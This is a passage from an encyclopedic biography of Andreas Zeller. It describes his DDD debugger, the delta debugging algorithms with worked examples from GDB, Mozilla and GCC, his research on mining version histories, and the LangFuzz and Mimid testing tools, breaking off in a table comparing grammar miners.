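# Andreas Zeller: career, delta debugging and research on software testing

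## Who is Andreas Zeller, and how did he come to work on debugging?

Andreas Zeller (born 28 October 1965 in Hanau) is a German computer scientist who develops methods for automatically finding out why programs fail. He is a professor of software engineering at Saarland University and a faculty member of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, both in Saarbrücken. Many programmers first heard of him in the 1990s through DDD, a free tool that draws a running program's data as a diagram. Researchers know him best for delta debugging, which finds the cause of a failure by automatically testing subsets of the differences between a working and a failing case. He later used the recorded histories of software projects to study their mistakes, and worked on fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

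### Defects and failures in a small program

GNU's *Debugging with DDD* (2023), the manual for DDD, begins with a short program that illustrates the basic terms. The program sorts the numbers that a user types after its name. Given 8 7 5 4 1 3, it prints 1 3 4 5 7 8, but given 8000 7000 5000 1000 4000, it prints 1000 1913 4000 5000 7000. The 8000 is missing, and the output includes 1913, which the user did not type. This is a failure, meaning wrong behaviour that a user or a test can observe. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result, in this case that the output contains the same five numbers in ascending order.

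The failure comes from a defect, a mistake in the program code that programmers commonly call a bug. The program passes its sorting routine a list and the list's length, but it takes the length from a counter that also includes the program's own name. Given five numbers, the routine therefore sorts six memory cells. The sixth holds whatever was there before, which in this run was 1913. The program then prints the first five cells. If the stray value is at least as large as every number typed, it ends up in the sixth cell and the output is correct, so many tests can miss the defect.

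A debugger is a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its data. In the manual's example, the programmer pauses inside the sorting routine, sees six values where there should be five, changes the length to 5 and resumes the program. The output is then correct, which confirms that the wrong length caused the failure. The fix is to subtract one in a single line. If an earlier version had done that subtraction, the failure would be a regression, which is a failure in something that used to work.

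Here the search takes minutes because the whole program fits on a page. In large programs it takes up much of the working day. CISPA's *Prestigious prize for research on software technology goes to Germany* (2018) cites a Cambridge University study that found developers spend half their programming time finding and repairing defects.

### From Darmstadt to Saarbrücken

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Zeller received a diploma in computer science with distinction from TU Darmstadt in 1991, then became a scientific assistant at TU Braunschweig, where he received his doctorate summa cum laude in 1997. His doctorate was on managing program versions. A large program exists in many versions, for different operating systems or customers, with and without a given change. Zeller described these versions in feature logic, a formal language that identifies versions by their attributes instead of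 by a serial number. A formula can select all versions that run on Linux and contain a certain correction, and a computer can check whether two such selections are compatible.

*Andreas Zeller*, his profile at Academia Europaea, the European academy of which he is a member, traces delta debugging and his research on project histories back to this doctorate. The doctorate is relevant to debugging because finding which of a hundred changes broke a program requires a way to build versions that contain only some of the changes.

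Zeller stayed in Braunschweig as a postdoctoral researcher until 1999, spent two years at the University of Passau, and came to Saarland University in 2001 as an associate professor. He has been a full professor there since 2003. He told Michely (2026), in *I have high standards when it comes to coolness*, that he had fewer than ten papers when he applied in Saarbrücken, the fewest of any candidate, and that he got the post because the committee read them. When he asked the dean how the university would measure his success, the dean said his job was to produce professors. His CV lists former postdocs in academic posts in Passau, Bochum, Madrid, Buenos Aires and Sydney.

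In 2019 he joined the faculty of CISPA, an IT security research centre that belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's organisation of large publicly funded research centres. He kept his university professorship but no longer heads the software engineering chair, which he had led since 2001. In 2018, while the centre was still being set up, CISPA reported that he was turning to security questions, such as how to protect cars against hackers. He had already chaired the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016. In *The Future of Automated Debugging and Software Testing* (2026), an interview in IEEE Computer Society, Zeller remarked that systems often have many defects that nobody may ever fix, but that vulnerabilities, the defects that attackers can exploit, do matter.

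Between these posts he was a guest at Microsoft Research in Redmond (2005, 2009 and 2011), the University of Washington (2005) and ETH Zürich (2007). He told the IEEE Computer Society that working with industry taught him that companies adopt a new method only if it fits easily into their existing products and processes.

He has tried this himself as a co-founder of Testfabrik AG, which generates and runs tests for web and mobile apps. Zeller's CV dates the founding to 2011, but *Andreas Zeller*, a biography for the 2018 International Conference on Software Engineering, and a CISPA release from the same year both give 2013. According to the CV, the company raised more than €1 million in start-up funding and grew to over 30 full-time employees, and Zeller chairs its supervisory board. He is also involved in a younger software-testing start-up, Inputlab.

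### The Dortmund talk

In *Relevance, Simplicity, and Innovation* (2018), a keynote lecture, Zeller traced his concern with usefulness to a humiliation at his first conference talk, on 9 November 1993 at the German software engineering conference in Dortmund. He was a doctoral student presenting NORA, an experimental programming environment from Braunschweig whose name stood for "no real acronym". Snelting, Fischer and colleagues (1993), in *Die inferenzbasierte Softwareentwicklungsumgebung NORA*, had argued that reusing old software requires complex analyses. NORA applied theorem provers, programs that carry out logical proofs, to such tasks.

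His main example that day was component search. A programmer who needs a function from a large library describes what the function must achieve, and the system finds one that provably does it. To find a sorting function, the programmer enters two conditions, where $a$ is the list before the call and $a'$ the list after it:

$$\forall i, j:\ i < j \Rightarrow a'[i] \le a'[j]$$

$$\forall x \in a \cup a':\ |\{i : x = a[i]\}| = |\{j : x = a'[j]\}|$$

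The upper formula requires the result to be in ascending order. The lower one requires every value to occur as often afterwards as before. Without it, a function that filled the list with zeros would qualify. (The faulty output with 1913 in it meets the upper condition and breaks the lower one.)

In the middle of this, a listener stood up and called out that when he needed a sorting function, he did "grep sort". Grep is a Unix command that lists every line containing a given piece of text. The audience of 100 to 150 people laughed. Zeller answered that his system could find a function even for someone who had no name for it. When he started again, another listener called the work "a solution looking for a problem", and nobody paid attention to the remaining slides.

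This account is Zeller's own, polished for a lecture almost 25 years later. He acknowledged that he could have claimed vindication, because theorem provers and related tools have since become central to program verification and testing, but he said instead that the hecklers were right. Programmers look for code by typing words into Google or Stack Overflow, and they want simple tools that work. The example supports this, at least for functions that have a name, because writing those two formulas correctly is harder than typing "sort". After the heckling, he began to ask whether his research was useful, and for whom.

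### GNU DDD

The practical result was DDD, the Data Display Debugger, which was Zeller's first success. He began it as a sideline with a student, Dorothea Lütkehaus, using parts that predated the Dortmund talk. According to the GNU manual, Zeller had written software for drawing data structures as boxes in 1990 and used it in his diploma thesis. In 1992 he built a graph editor on top of it for NORA, the project the Dortmund audience had laughed at. Lütkehaus made DDD from these pieces as her own diploma thesis in 1994. She added a window for the program text the following winter, Zeller completed the tool in early 1995, and the first public release followed in May.

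DDD added to existing debuggers a picture of how data are connected. Programs often link pieces of data with pointers, values that hold the memory address of another piece. In *Visual Debugging with DDD* (2001), an article for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Zeller gave the example of a list whose last element points back to its first. An ordinary debugger printed the list as text, so a programmer could discover the circle only by noticing that two addresses were the same. DDD drew each element as a box, and double-clicking a pointer opened the next box with an arrow leading to it. With another option on, DDD compared the memory addresses of all the boxes after every change and merged those with the same address, so that the arrow ran back to the first box. DDD could also plot arrays of numbers as graphs.

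DDD was a graphical interface to GDB, the GNU project's debugger, which programmers operate by typing commands. GDB did all the debugging. When a user clicked on a line to set a breakpoint, a place where the program should pause, DDD sent GDB the command to set it. DDD then read the breakpoint's number and location from GDB's reply and drew a stop sign beside the line. DDD handled every other action the same way.

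This design let DDD work with other command-line debuggers, including ones for Java, Perl and Python, without changing its interface. If the underlying debugger crashed, DDD could restart it without losing the breakpoints. Zeller conceded that the design made DDD slower and used more memory. DDD also had every weakness of the debugger it ran on. Its pictures could fit a list of 20 elements on the screen, but not a list of 1,000.

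DDD was popular with its users. Rojansky wrote in *DDD*, a review of version 2.1.1 for *Linux Journal*, that Unix had long lacked free graphical programming tools, and called the drawing of pointers one of DDD's most amazing features. Morin (1999), an enthusiast who had used DDD for more than two years, guessed in a talk to a user group that it had cut debugging time by half. He also listed complaints: DDD was a bit slow, used a lot of memory and was too sensitive to problems in the debugger beneath it. DDD became an official program of GNU, the free software project, and GNU's founder, Richard Stallman, wrote Zeller a letter. Developers around the world sent postcards of thanks, which Zeller said meant far more to him at the time than citations.

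DDD is still maintained, but no longer by Zeller. *DDD-3.4.0 Debbugger GUI released* (Eager, 2023) announced the first new version since 2009. GNU's *What is DDD?* gives 3.4.1 as the current version and lists Michael Eager and Stefan Eickeler as maintainers and Zeller as a former one. The Linux distribution Debian accepted version 3.4.1 in September 2026, but its status page for the package, *ddd*, shows that the package has had no regular maintainer there since September 2025.

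### Honours

Software engineering conferences give prizes to papers that have proved influential a decade or more after publication, and Zeller has won an unusual number of them. Michely's latest count, from July 2026, is eleven, up from nine six months earlier in *International honor* (Michely, 2026). The selected list on CISPA's profile of Zeller shows only one new award between those dates, so the two counts may follow different rules, perhaps on whether to include a runner-up place from 2015.

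The newest is the Impact Paper Award of SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which he received in July 2026 at the conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE) in Montreal. It went to "When do changes induce fixes?", a 2005 workshop paper by Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Zeller that linked defect records to the code changes behind them. SIGSOFT credits the paper with enabling a new generation of empirical studies and tools. It had already won a ten-year award in 2015, so the eleven awards cover fewer than eleven papers.

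The Harlan D. Mills Award is the most recent honour for Zeller's work as a whole. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Andreas Zeller Honored for Lifetime Achievement* describes it as the most important international distinction in software engineering. The IEEE Computer Society's *Harlan D. Mills Award* describes it as a prize for sustained contributions to practice and research through sound theory, but does not call it the most important. ACM SIGSOFT's *Outstanding Research Award* lists Zeller as the 2018 recipient without giving a reason, so the reason below comes from his employer.

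| Year | Honour | Stated reason | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | ACM Fellow | Contributions to automated debugging and mining software archives | ICSE |
| 2018 | ACM SIGSOFT Outstanding Research Award | Delta debugging, and techniques for finding likely sources of error in programmers' archives | CISPA |
| 2019 | Fellow of IFIP, the International Federation for Information Processing | Substantial and enduring contributions to the information and communications industry (the general criterion) | Zeller |
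| 2025 | ACM SIGSOFT Influential Educator Award | None given | CISPA |
| 2026 | Fellow of IEEE, the international engineering association | Contributions to analysing software and its development process | Michely |
| 2026 | Harlan D. Mills Award | Sustained contributions to debugging, program analysis, mining software repositories and automated test generation | IEEE Computer Society |

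## How does delta debugging find the cause of a failure?

In July 1998 a user at Motorola reported that DDD no longer worked properly with GDB 4.17, the new release of its underlying debugger. Under GDB 4.16, a program started from DDD received the arguments that the user had set for it, but under GDB 4.17 the arguments were lost. The cause therefore had to lie in the 178,000 lines that differed between the two releases.

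Zeller's *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999), the paper that introduced delta debugging, describes how he automated the search. His prototype, WYNOT (for "worked yesterday, not today"), divided the 178,000 lines into 8,721 separate changes. It then applied some of the changes to the old GDB, built the result and tested whether the failure occurred. Each round took about six minutes, so trying the changes one at a time would have taken 37 days.

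WYNOT instead tested groups of changes, which were random at first. Most of these groups gave no usable result, because a change often depends on another that is missing. WYNOT then made the groups smaller. At test 458, with groups of 36 changes, one group reproduced the failure, and 12 more tests narrowed it to a single change, for a total of 470 tests and 48 hours. Zeller then grouped related changes by directory, by file and by the names of the variables and functions they used. When a build failed, WYNOT also added every change that contained a name from the error messages and tried again. This run found the same change after 289 tests and 20 hours.

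The failure occurred because a line in a GDB help message that had begun "Set arguments" now began "Set argument list". GDB used the same wording when it reported a program's arguments, and DDD, which reads GDB's replies as text, could not interpret the new version. Zeller first undid the change in GDB and later adapted DDD.

The new wording was better English than the old, so the defect, if there was one, was DDD's reliance on the exact words. Delta debugging finds a difference that determines whether the failure occurs, but a programmer still has to judge what to fix.

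### Earlier work and the talk in Toulouse

Others had automated such searches before Zeller. He credits Ness and Ngo, who in 1997 described a method used for compiler development at Cray Research. When a regression test failed, their system applied the recent changes from the project's archive one by one, in their original order, until the test failed. The developers could then remove that change and continue with a working compiler.

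This requires an archive of ordered changes, which Zeller did not have for GDB. It also looks for a single change that causes the failure. Sometimes two changes are harmless separately but cause a failure together, especially when developers merge work they did in parallel. Zeller's 1999 algorithm covers this case. If each half of the changes passes the test without the other, the algorithm searches each half in turn while leaving the other half applied. In his example, the third and sixth of eight changes cause a failure only in combination, and the algorithm finds both in seven tests.

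The order of the changes still helps when it is known. A version of DDD crashed when a user started it with the name of a nonexistent file, and the archive held 344 small changes made since the last good version. WYNOT needed 31 tests when it grouped the changes at random, but only 12 when it used their dates.

Zeller presented the method in Toulouse on 9 September 1999. By his account in the 2018 keynote, the audience applauded, but outside the room an agitated senior professor from France told him that something so simple should not have got into a scientific conference. Zeller did not say what he answered at the time. His reply came in the 2026 interview with the IEEE Computer Society: "But it took me a year to get it that simple!" (In the keynote he thought he had published nothing in 1997 or 1998, but the Toulouse paper cites one of his own publications from each year.)

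Zeller said in an interview that people already knew how to simplify inputs by hand. He saw the discovery as the order in which to remove parts of the input, starting with large chunks and moving gradually to smaller ones.

### The ddmin algorithm

That idea is clearest in ddmin, the version that shrinks a failing input. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, apply it to anything that divides into elements, such as the characters of a file or a user's mouse clicks. It needs an automated test with three possible outcomes. The test fails if the failure occurs and passes if it does not. It is unresolved if it gives no clear answer, for instance because the program could not run. At the start, the complete input must fail and the empty one must pass. The algorithm then works as follows:

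1. Split the failing input into two parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, discard the rest and go back to step 1 with that part.
3. Otherwise, test each complement, meaning everything except one part. If a complement fails, discard the part that was left out and go back to step 2 with the remaining parts.
4. If nothing failed, split the input into twice as many parts, or into single elements if there are too few for that, and go back to step 2.
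5. Stop when the parts are single elements and no test in steps 2 and 3 fails.

Removing large parts takes fewer tests than removing small ones, but is more likely to make the failure disappear. The algorithm therefore moves to smaller parts only when it can make no progress with larger ones.

Zeller and Hildebrandt's example has eight changes, and the failure occurs only when changes 1, 7 and 8 are all present. A test with all three fails, a test with none of them passes, and a test with only one or two is unresolved. Each row below is one round of the algorithm.

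| Changes left | Tests of the parts | Tests of the complements | Tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} unresolved | The same two sets | 2 |
| 1 to 8 | {3,4} and {5,6} pass; {1,2} and {7,8} unresolved | Without {1,2} unresolved; without {3,4} fails | 6 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Already known | Without {1,2} unresolved; without {5,6} fails | 2 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Already known | The same two sets | 0 |
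| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 passes; 1, 7 and 8 unresolved | Without 1 unresolved; without 2 fails | 6 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Already known | Without 1, without 7 and without 8 unresolved | 3 |

The total is 19 tests. The sets {5,6,7,8} and {7,8} are each tested twice, so a program that stored every result would need only 17.

The result is 1-minimal: no single element can go without the failure disappearing. For a set of elements $c$, this means

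$$\text{test}(c) = \text{fail} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{test}(c \setminus \{\delta\}) \neq \text{fail} \ \text{ for every } \delta \in c.$$

A 1-minimal input may not be the smallest one that fails. Removing two elements together might preserve the failure even though removing either one alone does not, and a completely different failing subset might be smaller. An algorithm that uses only test results would have to try every subset to be certain of finding the smallest, and $n$ elements have $2^n$ subsets. For 100 elements, that is about $10^{30}$ tests.

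Zeller and Hildebrandt proved that ddmin needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ elements, or 10,300 for 100 elements. In the worst case, every test is unresolved until the parts are single elements, which takes up to $4n$ tests. Each later round removes one element, and only with its last test, which adds another $n^2 - n$ tests. In the best case, where one element causes the failure and every test that includes it fails, ddmin works like a binary search and needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests, or 13 for 100 elements.

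### What the method did with Mozilla

In July 1999, the database of Mozilla, the open-source browser project behind Netscape 6, contained more than 370 defect reports that nobody had yet reduced to the essentials. Netscape asked volunteers to do this by hand and promised a T-shirt signed by the engineers to anyone who simplified 20 reports.

Zeller and Hildebrandt took one report from the database, about a crash while printing a web page. They recorded the mouse and keyboard input that led to the crash so that WYNOT could replay it automatically. In 82 tests over 21 minutes, ddmin cut 95 user actions to three: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The reporter had also described changing the page margins, which turned out to be irrelevant.

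The page had 896 lines of HTML. Delta debugging reduced them to one line after 57 tests, and a further run on that line's characters left only `<SELECT>`, the tag for a selection list. This simplified a report with half a dozen instructions to the statement that printing a page with a selection list crashes the browser.

Delta debugging requires an automated test, which somebody has to write. The test also determines which failure the algorithm isolates. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to six Unix programs and minimised the inputs that crashed them. For nroff, which formats documents, ddmin reduced one input of 1,000 characters to two when any crash counted as a failure, but those two characters triggered a different failure from the original one. When the crash had to occur at the same place in the program, reached through the same sequence of function calls, ddmin reduced the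 input to 60 characters.

### Isolating a difference instead

The number of tests ddmin needed varied widely in the same experiments. A plotting program crashed on a single letter, and ddmin found it among a million characters in 24 tests. Flex, a programming tool, crashed only on inputs of at least 2,121 characters of a certain kind. For Flex, ddmin needed between 10,619 and 17,960 tests because it had to check that each remaining character was necessary.

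Zeller and Hildebrandt therefore added a more general algorithm, dd, which narrows the difference between a failing input and a passing one. As in ddmin, a smaller input that fails becomes the new failing input, but dd also uses any larger input that passes as the new passing input. It stops when the difference between the two is 1-minimal. On the line of HTML from the Mozilla case, dd took 7 tests where ddmin took 26, and the difference it found was the opening angle bracket, without which the browser treated the tag as ordinary text. For flex, the number of tests fell to between 23 and 51, even with the stricter check on where the crash occurred.

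This faster method can leave the programmer with more to read, as Zeller and Hildebrandt acknowledged. In the flex case, the isolated difference was one character, but the passing input contained about 7,800 others, and a programmer may have to read them to understand why adding one more causes a crash.

Zeller's magazine article *Automated Debugging* (2001) reports 97 tests for the GDB case, instead of the 289 in the Toulouse paper, because he used newer algorithms. On the same 8,721 changes, ddmin needed 288 tests and dd needed 187. Grouping the changes by directory, file and function reduced dd's total to 97 tests, which took about six and a half hours on a faster computer. Every run ended at the same change, a reworded message.

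### Inputs with a structure

Both algorithms cut text without regard to its meaning, which slows them down on inputs that must follow strict rules. Zeller and Hildebrandt had a 755-character C program that crashed GCC, the GNU project's compiler, which translates C into machine code. It took only two tests to cut the program to 188 characters, but another 731 tests to cut it to 77, because most of the shortened versions were no longer valid C.

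The results can also stay large. In HTML and XML, an opening tag usually needs a closing one. Removing either alone makes the document invalid, so ddmin may keep a useless pair, and the result still counts as 1-minimal.

Zeller and Hildebrandt had suggested using knowledge of the input's structure. In 2006, Misherghi and Su's *HDD* developed this suggestion into Hierarchical Delta Debugging. Their program first parses the input into a tree. For a C program, the functions are near the top, the statements below them and the parts of each expression below those. It then runs ddmin on one level at a time, starting at the top, so that removing an irrelevant function also removes everything inside it. In a markup file, an opening tag and its closing tag belong to the same node, so they are removed together.

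The table gives their results for two C programs that crashed GCC and one XML file that crashed Mozilla. "GCC example" is their version of Zeller and Hildebrandt's program. Tokens are the words and symbols of C.

| Input | Original size | ddmin | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC example | 277 tokens | 680 tests, 53 tokens left | 86 tests, 51 tokens left |
| Second C program | 420 tokens | 3,727 tests, 102 tokens left | 144 tests, 57 tokens left |
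| XML file, by line | 433 lines | 1,092 tests, 92 lines left | 124 tests, 8 lines left |

Ddmin could not finish on the XML file when it worked on single characters. The hierarchical method takes more work to set up, since each language needs a parser and rules for what may be removed, and Misherghi and Su found this tedious for C. It also gains little on inputs without much nesting. A single pass from top to bottom does not guarantee a 1-minimal result, because removing a statement can make a declaration higher up unnecessary. Repeating the passes until nothing more disappeared cut the second C program from 57 tokens to 19, using 304 tests in total.

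### From inputs to the inside of a program

With a minimal input, a programmer can trigger a failure but still doesn't know where in the code to look. In 2002 Zeller extended delta debugging to program states, meaning the values of all variables at a given moment. The method compares a run that fails with a similar one that works. A debugger pauses both at the same point, copies some of the values from the failing run into the working one, and resumes the working run. If it now fails in the same way, the copied values include a cause. Delta debugging then narrows them down like any other set of differences.

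In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) demonstrate delta debugging on a version of the sorting program from the DDD manual. The program sorts 9 8 7 correctly, but given 11 and 14 it prints 0 and 11. At the start of the sorting routine, the two runs differ in 12 values. Delta debugging narrows these to one, a zero in the third memory cell. Putting this zero into the working run makes it print 0 8 9.

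Repeating the search at several moments gives a cause-effect chain, which traces the failure from the input through the program's variables to the wrong output. Zeller tried this on GCC with a short C function that crashed the compiler only if it contained "+ 1.0". Halfway through the compiler's run, the working and failing states differed in 871 places, and 44 tests reduced these to one, an extra node for the plus sign in the tree that GCC builds from a program. Shortly before the crash, the states differed in 1,224 places, and 15 tests isolated a link that made a node of this tree its own grandchild, so GCC followed the links in a circle until it crashed.

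The chain still left it to the programmer to find the code responsible. Cleve and Zeller added a search for the moments when one variable stops being the cause and another takes over. In the sorting program, the first such change happens around the call to the sorting routine, where the program passes the wrong length. In GCC, the last change of cause was one step from the defect. When the compiler rewrote $(a+b) \times c$ as $a \times c + b \times c$, it used the same piece of its tree for both copies of $c$, which created the circle. The next GCC release copied that piece instead. By Cleve and Zeller's count, a programmer starting from the last change of cause had to examine 2 of GCC's 338,000 lines. Computing the diagnosis took about 12 hours, mostly because access to the program's state through the debugger was slow.

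GCC was a favourable case. Cleve and Zeller also tried the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs, each with a planted defect. They measured how much code a programmer would have to read, starting from the suggested locations, before reaching the defect. In 26 percent of the cases, the programmer would have to read a tenth of the code or less, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method. They based their claim to have done twice as well on a figure of 36 percent, which assumes that the programmer also skips places that could not have contributed to the failure. In 45 percent of the cases, every method they compared left at least two fifths of the code to read. The measure also assumes that the programmer recognises a defect on sight, and Cleve and Zeller noted that only studies with people could show how much this matters.

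## What did he work on after delta debugging?

In the early 2000s, Zeller also began to look for software defects by analyzing the records that projects keep, an approach called mining software repositories. A project's version archive stores each change with its author, date and a short message, and a separate database usually holds failure reports. Delta debugging, by contrast, needs a runnable program and a test that can fail.

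Zeller worked on this mainly with his doctoral student Thomas Zimmermann. One of their findings, which Zeller described in the 2018 keynote, was that whenever developers changed a certain program file, they also changed a picture in the documentation. The file contained a database query and the picture showed how the database was organised, so a change to the database affected both. A tool that analyses only program code would miss this connection.

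### Who changed this also changed that

Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues built ROSE, a tool that finds such connections automatically, and described it in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (2004). They modelled ROSE on Amazon's "Customers who bought this book also bought" feature. ROSE first groups changes into commits, the sets of changes that developers submit together. The archives of the time recorded each file separately, so ROSE joins changes by the same author with the same message if they are at most 200 seconds apart. It ignores commits that affect more than 30 items, because these are often merges of whole lines of development.

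ROSE then counts. In an example from Eclipse, a programming environment, developers have changed a list of user preferences in 8 commits. In 7 of them, they also changed the function that sets the default values and a file of properties. The rule that whoever changes the list ($A$) also changes the other two items ($B$) therefore has a confidence of

$$\text{conf}(A \Rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{commits that changed both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{commits that changed } A} = \frac{7}{8} = 0.875.$$

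When a programmer next edits the list, ROSE shows up to ten other places to look at, with the highest confidence first.

To test the suggestions, Zimmermann and colleagues replayed 10,761 commits from eight open-source projects. They gave ROSE one changed item from a commit and the history before it, then compared its suggestions with what the developer had changed. On average, 26 percent of the suggestions were correct, and the suggestions covered 15 percent of the other changes in the commit. At least one of the first three suggestions was correct in 64 percent of cases. This figure was 89 percent for the compiler GCC, which was stable, but 46 percent for the office suite KOffice, whose developers were adding many features and so writing new functions, which ROSE could not predict from past changes.

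ROSE can also warn a programmer who seems to have forgotten something. When Zimmermann and colleagues removed one item from each commit, ROSE identified the missing item in only 4 percent of cases. It raised a false alarm on 2 percent of complete commits, and they concluded that programmers should take its warnings seriously. Whether programmers should do so depends on how often they forget something, which the researchers did not measure. If one commit in ten were incomplete, 1,000 commits would produce about 4 correct warnings and 18 false ones.

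Zeller said in the keynote that Zimmermann called him two hours before the submission deadline to say that he had pushed both measures of accuracy above 90 percent. Zeller told him to check again. An hour later Zimmermann found that he had accidentally trained the tool on the commits he was testing it on, so they submitted the paper with the old, lower values. The reviewers did not know what to do with the paper, but accepted it.

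Zeller concluded that the modest figures had not mattered, because the approach was entirely new and there was nothing to compare it with. He also called it luck. Gail Murphy and her student Annie Ying had the same idea and similar results, but did not submit to that conference because they wanted better figures first. "Entirely new" is a little too strong, because the 2004 paper cites several earlier tools that used version histories. Its advance was to link individual functions and variables and measure how well the links predicted later changes.

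### Tracing a fix back to its cause

A version archive also contains the changes that introduced defects, but nobody labels them as such. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, found a way to identify them:

1. Find the commits that fix a defect. Developers often write the number of the defect report in the message, as in "Fixed bug 53784". The method checks such numbers against the database, for example by looking at whether the report counts as fixed and who was responsible for it.
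2. Take the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and look up which earlier commit last touched each of them.
3. Set aside earlier commits that came after the failure report, because they cannot have caused that failure.

In their example, a user reports a failure on 3 April 2003, and the later fix changes three lines. The archive shows that developers last edited these lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. Only the February commit is old enough to be the cause, and its version of the line divides by zero.

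This method needs no test or running program, so it can analyze years of history at once. Its evidence is weaker than that of delta debugging, which shows that the failure appears or disappears with the change. A fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, leaves nothing to trace. The method also depends on developers' habits, and it could link only 47 percent of the fixed defects in Eclipse and 55 percent in Mozilla to a commit.

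Śliwerski and colleagues applied it to almost 190,000 commits from the two projects. Commits that later needed a fix were larger than the others, averaging 7.5 files against 2.6 in Eclipse and 5.2 against 2.0 in Mozilla. Some of this difference is expected, since a larger commit has more lines that a later fix could touch. In Eclipse, 24 percent of fixes needed another fix later, compared with 8 percent of other changes. In Mozilla, the figures were 45 and 38 percent.

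The paper's subtitle, "(On Fridays.)", became its best-known joke, but the Friday effect in Eclipse was tiny. In that project, 12.2 percent of Friday's changes later needed a fix, compared with 12.1 percent on Thursdays and 11.4 percent on average. The difference was clearer in Mozilla, at 46.2 percent on Fridays and 41.5 percent on average.

### Commits that mix several tasks

Both methods assume that the changes in a commit belong together. But a developer may well fix a defect, add a feature and tidy up some code in a single commit. ROSE then links unrelated functions, and the search for the cause of the defect follows the tidied lines back to commits that didn't introduce it.

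In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller measured how often developers combine unrelated changes in one commit. They reviewed more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects by hand and found that between 7 and 20 percent of the defect fixes in each project also contained other work. The true share could be much higher, because they classified a commit only when they had no doubt. Of 3,047 defect fixes, they counted 298 as mixed and 251 as pure, and left the remaining four fifths undecided.

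They then wrote a program to separate the mixed commits. It groups changes that are close together in the code, use the same variables, call each other's functions or have often occurred together before. After the separation, 16.6 percent of the source files had a different number of defects attributed to them. Of the files that had ranked as the most defect-prone, 17 percent no longer did, although this varied between 6 and 50 percent. On artificial mixtures of two commits, where Herzig and Zeller knew the right answer, the program put about 80 percent of the changes in the right group, so some of the corrected defect counts must be wrong.

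According to the longer journal version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, the errors make little difference to models that predict only whether a file has any defects. Models that predict the number of defects became more accurate after the tangled changes were separated.

Even a correct count of fixes can be misleading. In 2005, Śliwerski and colleagues suggested checking whether changes by particular groups of developers led to more fixes. In 2026, Zeller told the IEEE Computer Society that the most important mistake people make with such data is to rate individuals or groups by it. In some projects he had studied, the person whose code needed the most fixes was the project lead, who had taken on the riskiest tasks because nobody else had the expertise. At one company, he found a piece of code that seemed to need fixing every other day. It communicated with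 hardware from several vendors, who had already manufactured thousands of products with mistakes in them, and changing the software was the easiest way to work around those mistakes. Zeller said he has since always asked the people in charge what his numbers mean.

### LangFuzz

In the keynote, Zeller described his move from debugging to software archives as the first of many. He had since tried dozens of fields, not always successfully, and estimated that understanding a new one takes one to two years. Test generation became the most important of these fields.

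A web browser's JavaScript interpreter, which runs the programs in web pages, is difficult to fuzz because it rejects invalid programs, and random characters almost never form a valid one. An input grammar, a set of rules that describes which inputs are syntactically valid, solves part of the problem. But a program can follow the grammar and still be invalid, for instance because it uses a variable it never declared.

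*Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (Holler, Herzig and Zeller, 2012) presented LangFuzz, which gets around this by reusing existing code. It parses sample programs with the grammar, cuts them into fragments and recombines these into new programs. *Fuzzing with Input Fragments*, a chapter of Zeller's online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, explains that fragments of valid code are more likely to respect the rules that the grammar leaves out. Some of the fragments come from programs that made an interpreter fail in the past, so they are useful for finding related defects.

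In three months, LangFuzz found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter and 18 defects that crashed the interpreter for PHP, a language for web servers. Christian Holler, the first author, worked at Mozilla, so the tool went straight to people who could use it. For JavaScript interpreters, *CodeAlchemist* (2019), a paper on a competing fuzzer, later gave a total of more than 2,300 defects since 2011, while *The Fuzzing Book* gives more than 2,600.

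### Recovering a grammar from a program

LangFuzz needs a grammar, and for many input formats nobody has written one. Specification mining tries to fill such gaps by inferring what a program does or accepts from its code or executions. In 2011 Zeller received a €2.2 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) for SPECMATE, a specification mining project. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the plan was to generate tests that would provide more executions to learn from, and to use artificial defects to measure how good the tests were.

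CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists three main results. Grammar mining infers a program's input language. App mining compares an app's advertised behaviour with its actual behaviour to find suspicious apps. Sandbox mining records an app's behaviour during testing and later blocks any behaviour not seen in the tests.

Mimid, a grammar miner from 2019, uses the fact that many programs have a separate function for reading each kind of input element, such as a number or an expression in brackets. It runs the program on sample inputs and records which function was active when the program last read each character. The nesting of the functions gives the structure of each input, and Mimid combines the structures of many samples into a grammar. An earlier tool, Autogram, tracked the data passed between functions instead, so it had trouble with programs that pass every function the whole input and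 a position in it.

*Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (2019) compared the two on the same samples. The table shows how many inputs the program accepted out of 1,000 generated from each grammar.

| Program | Mimid's grammar | Autogram's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| urlparse.py | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| microjson.py | 987 | 538 |
| cgidecode.py | 1,000 | 478 |
| calc.py | 1,000 | 365 |
| mathexpr.py | 875 | 303 |
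| netrc.py | 1,000 | 0 |

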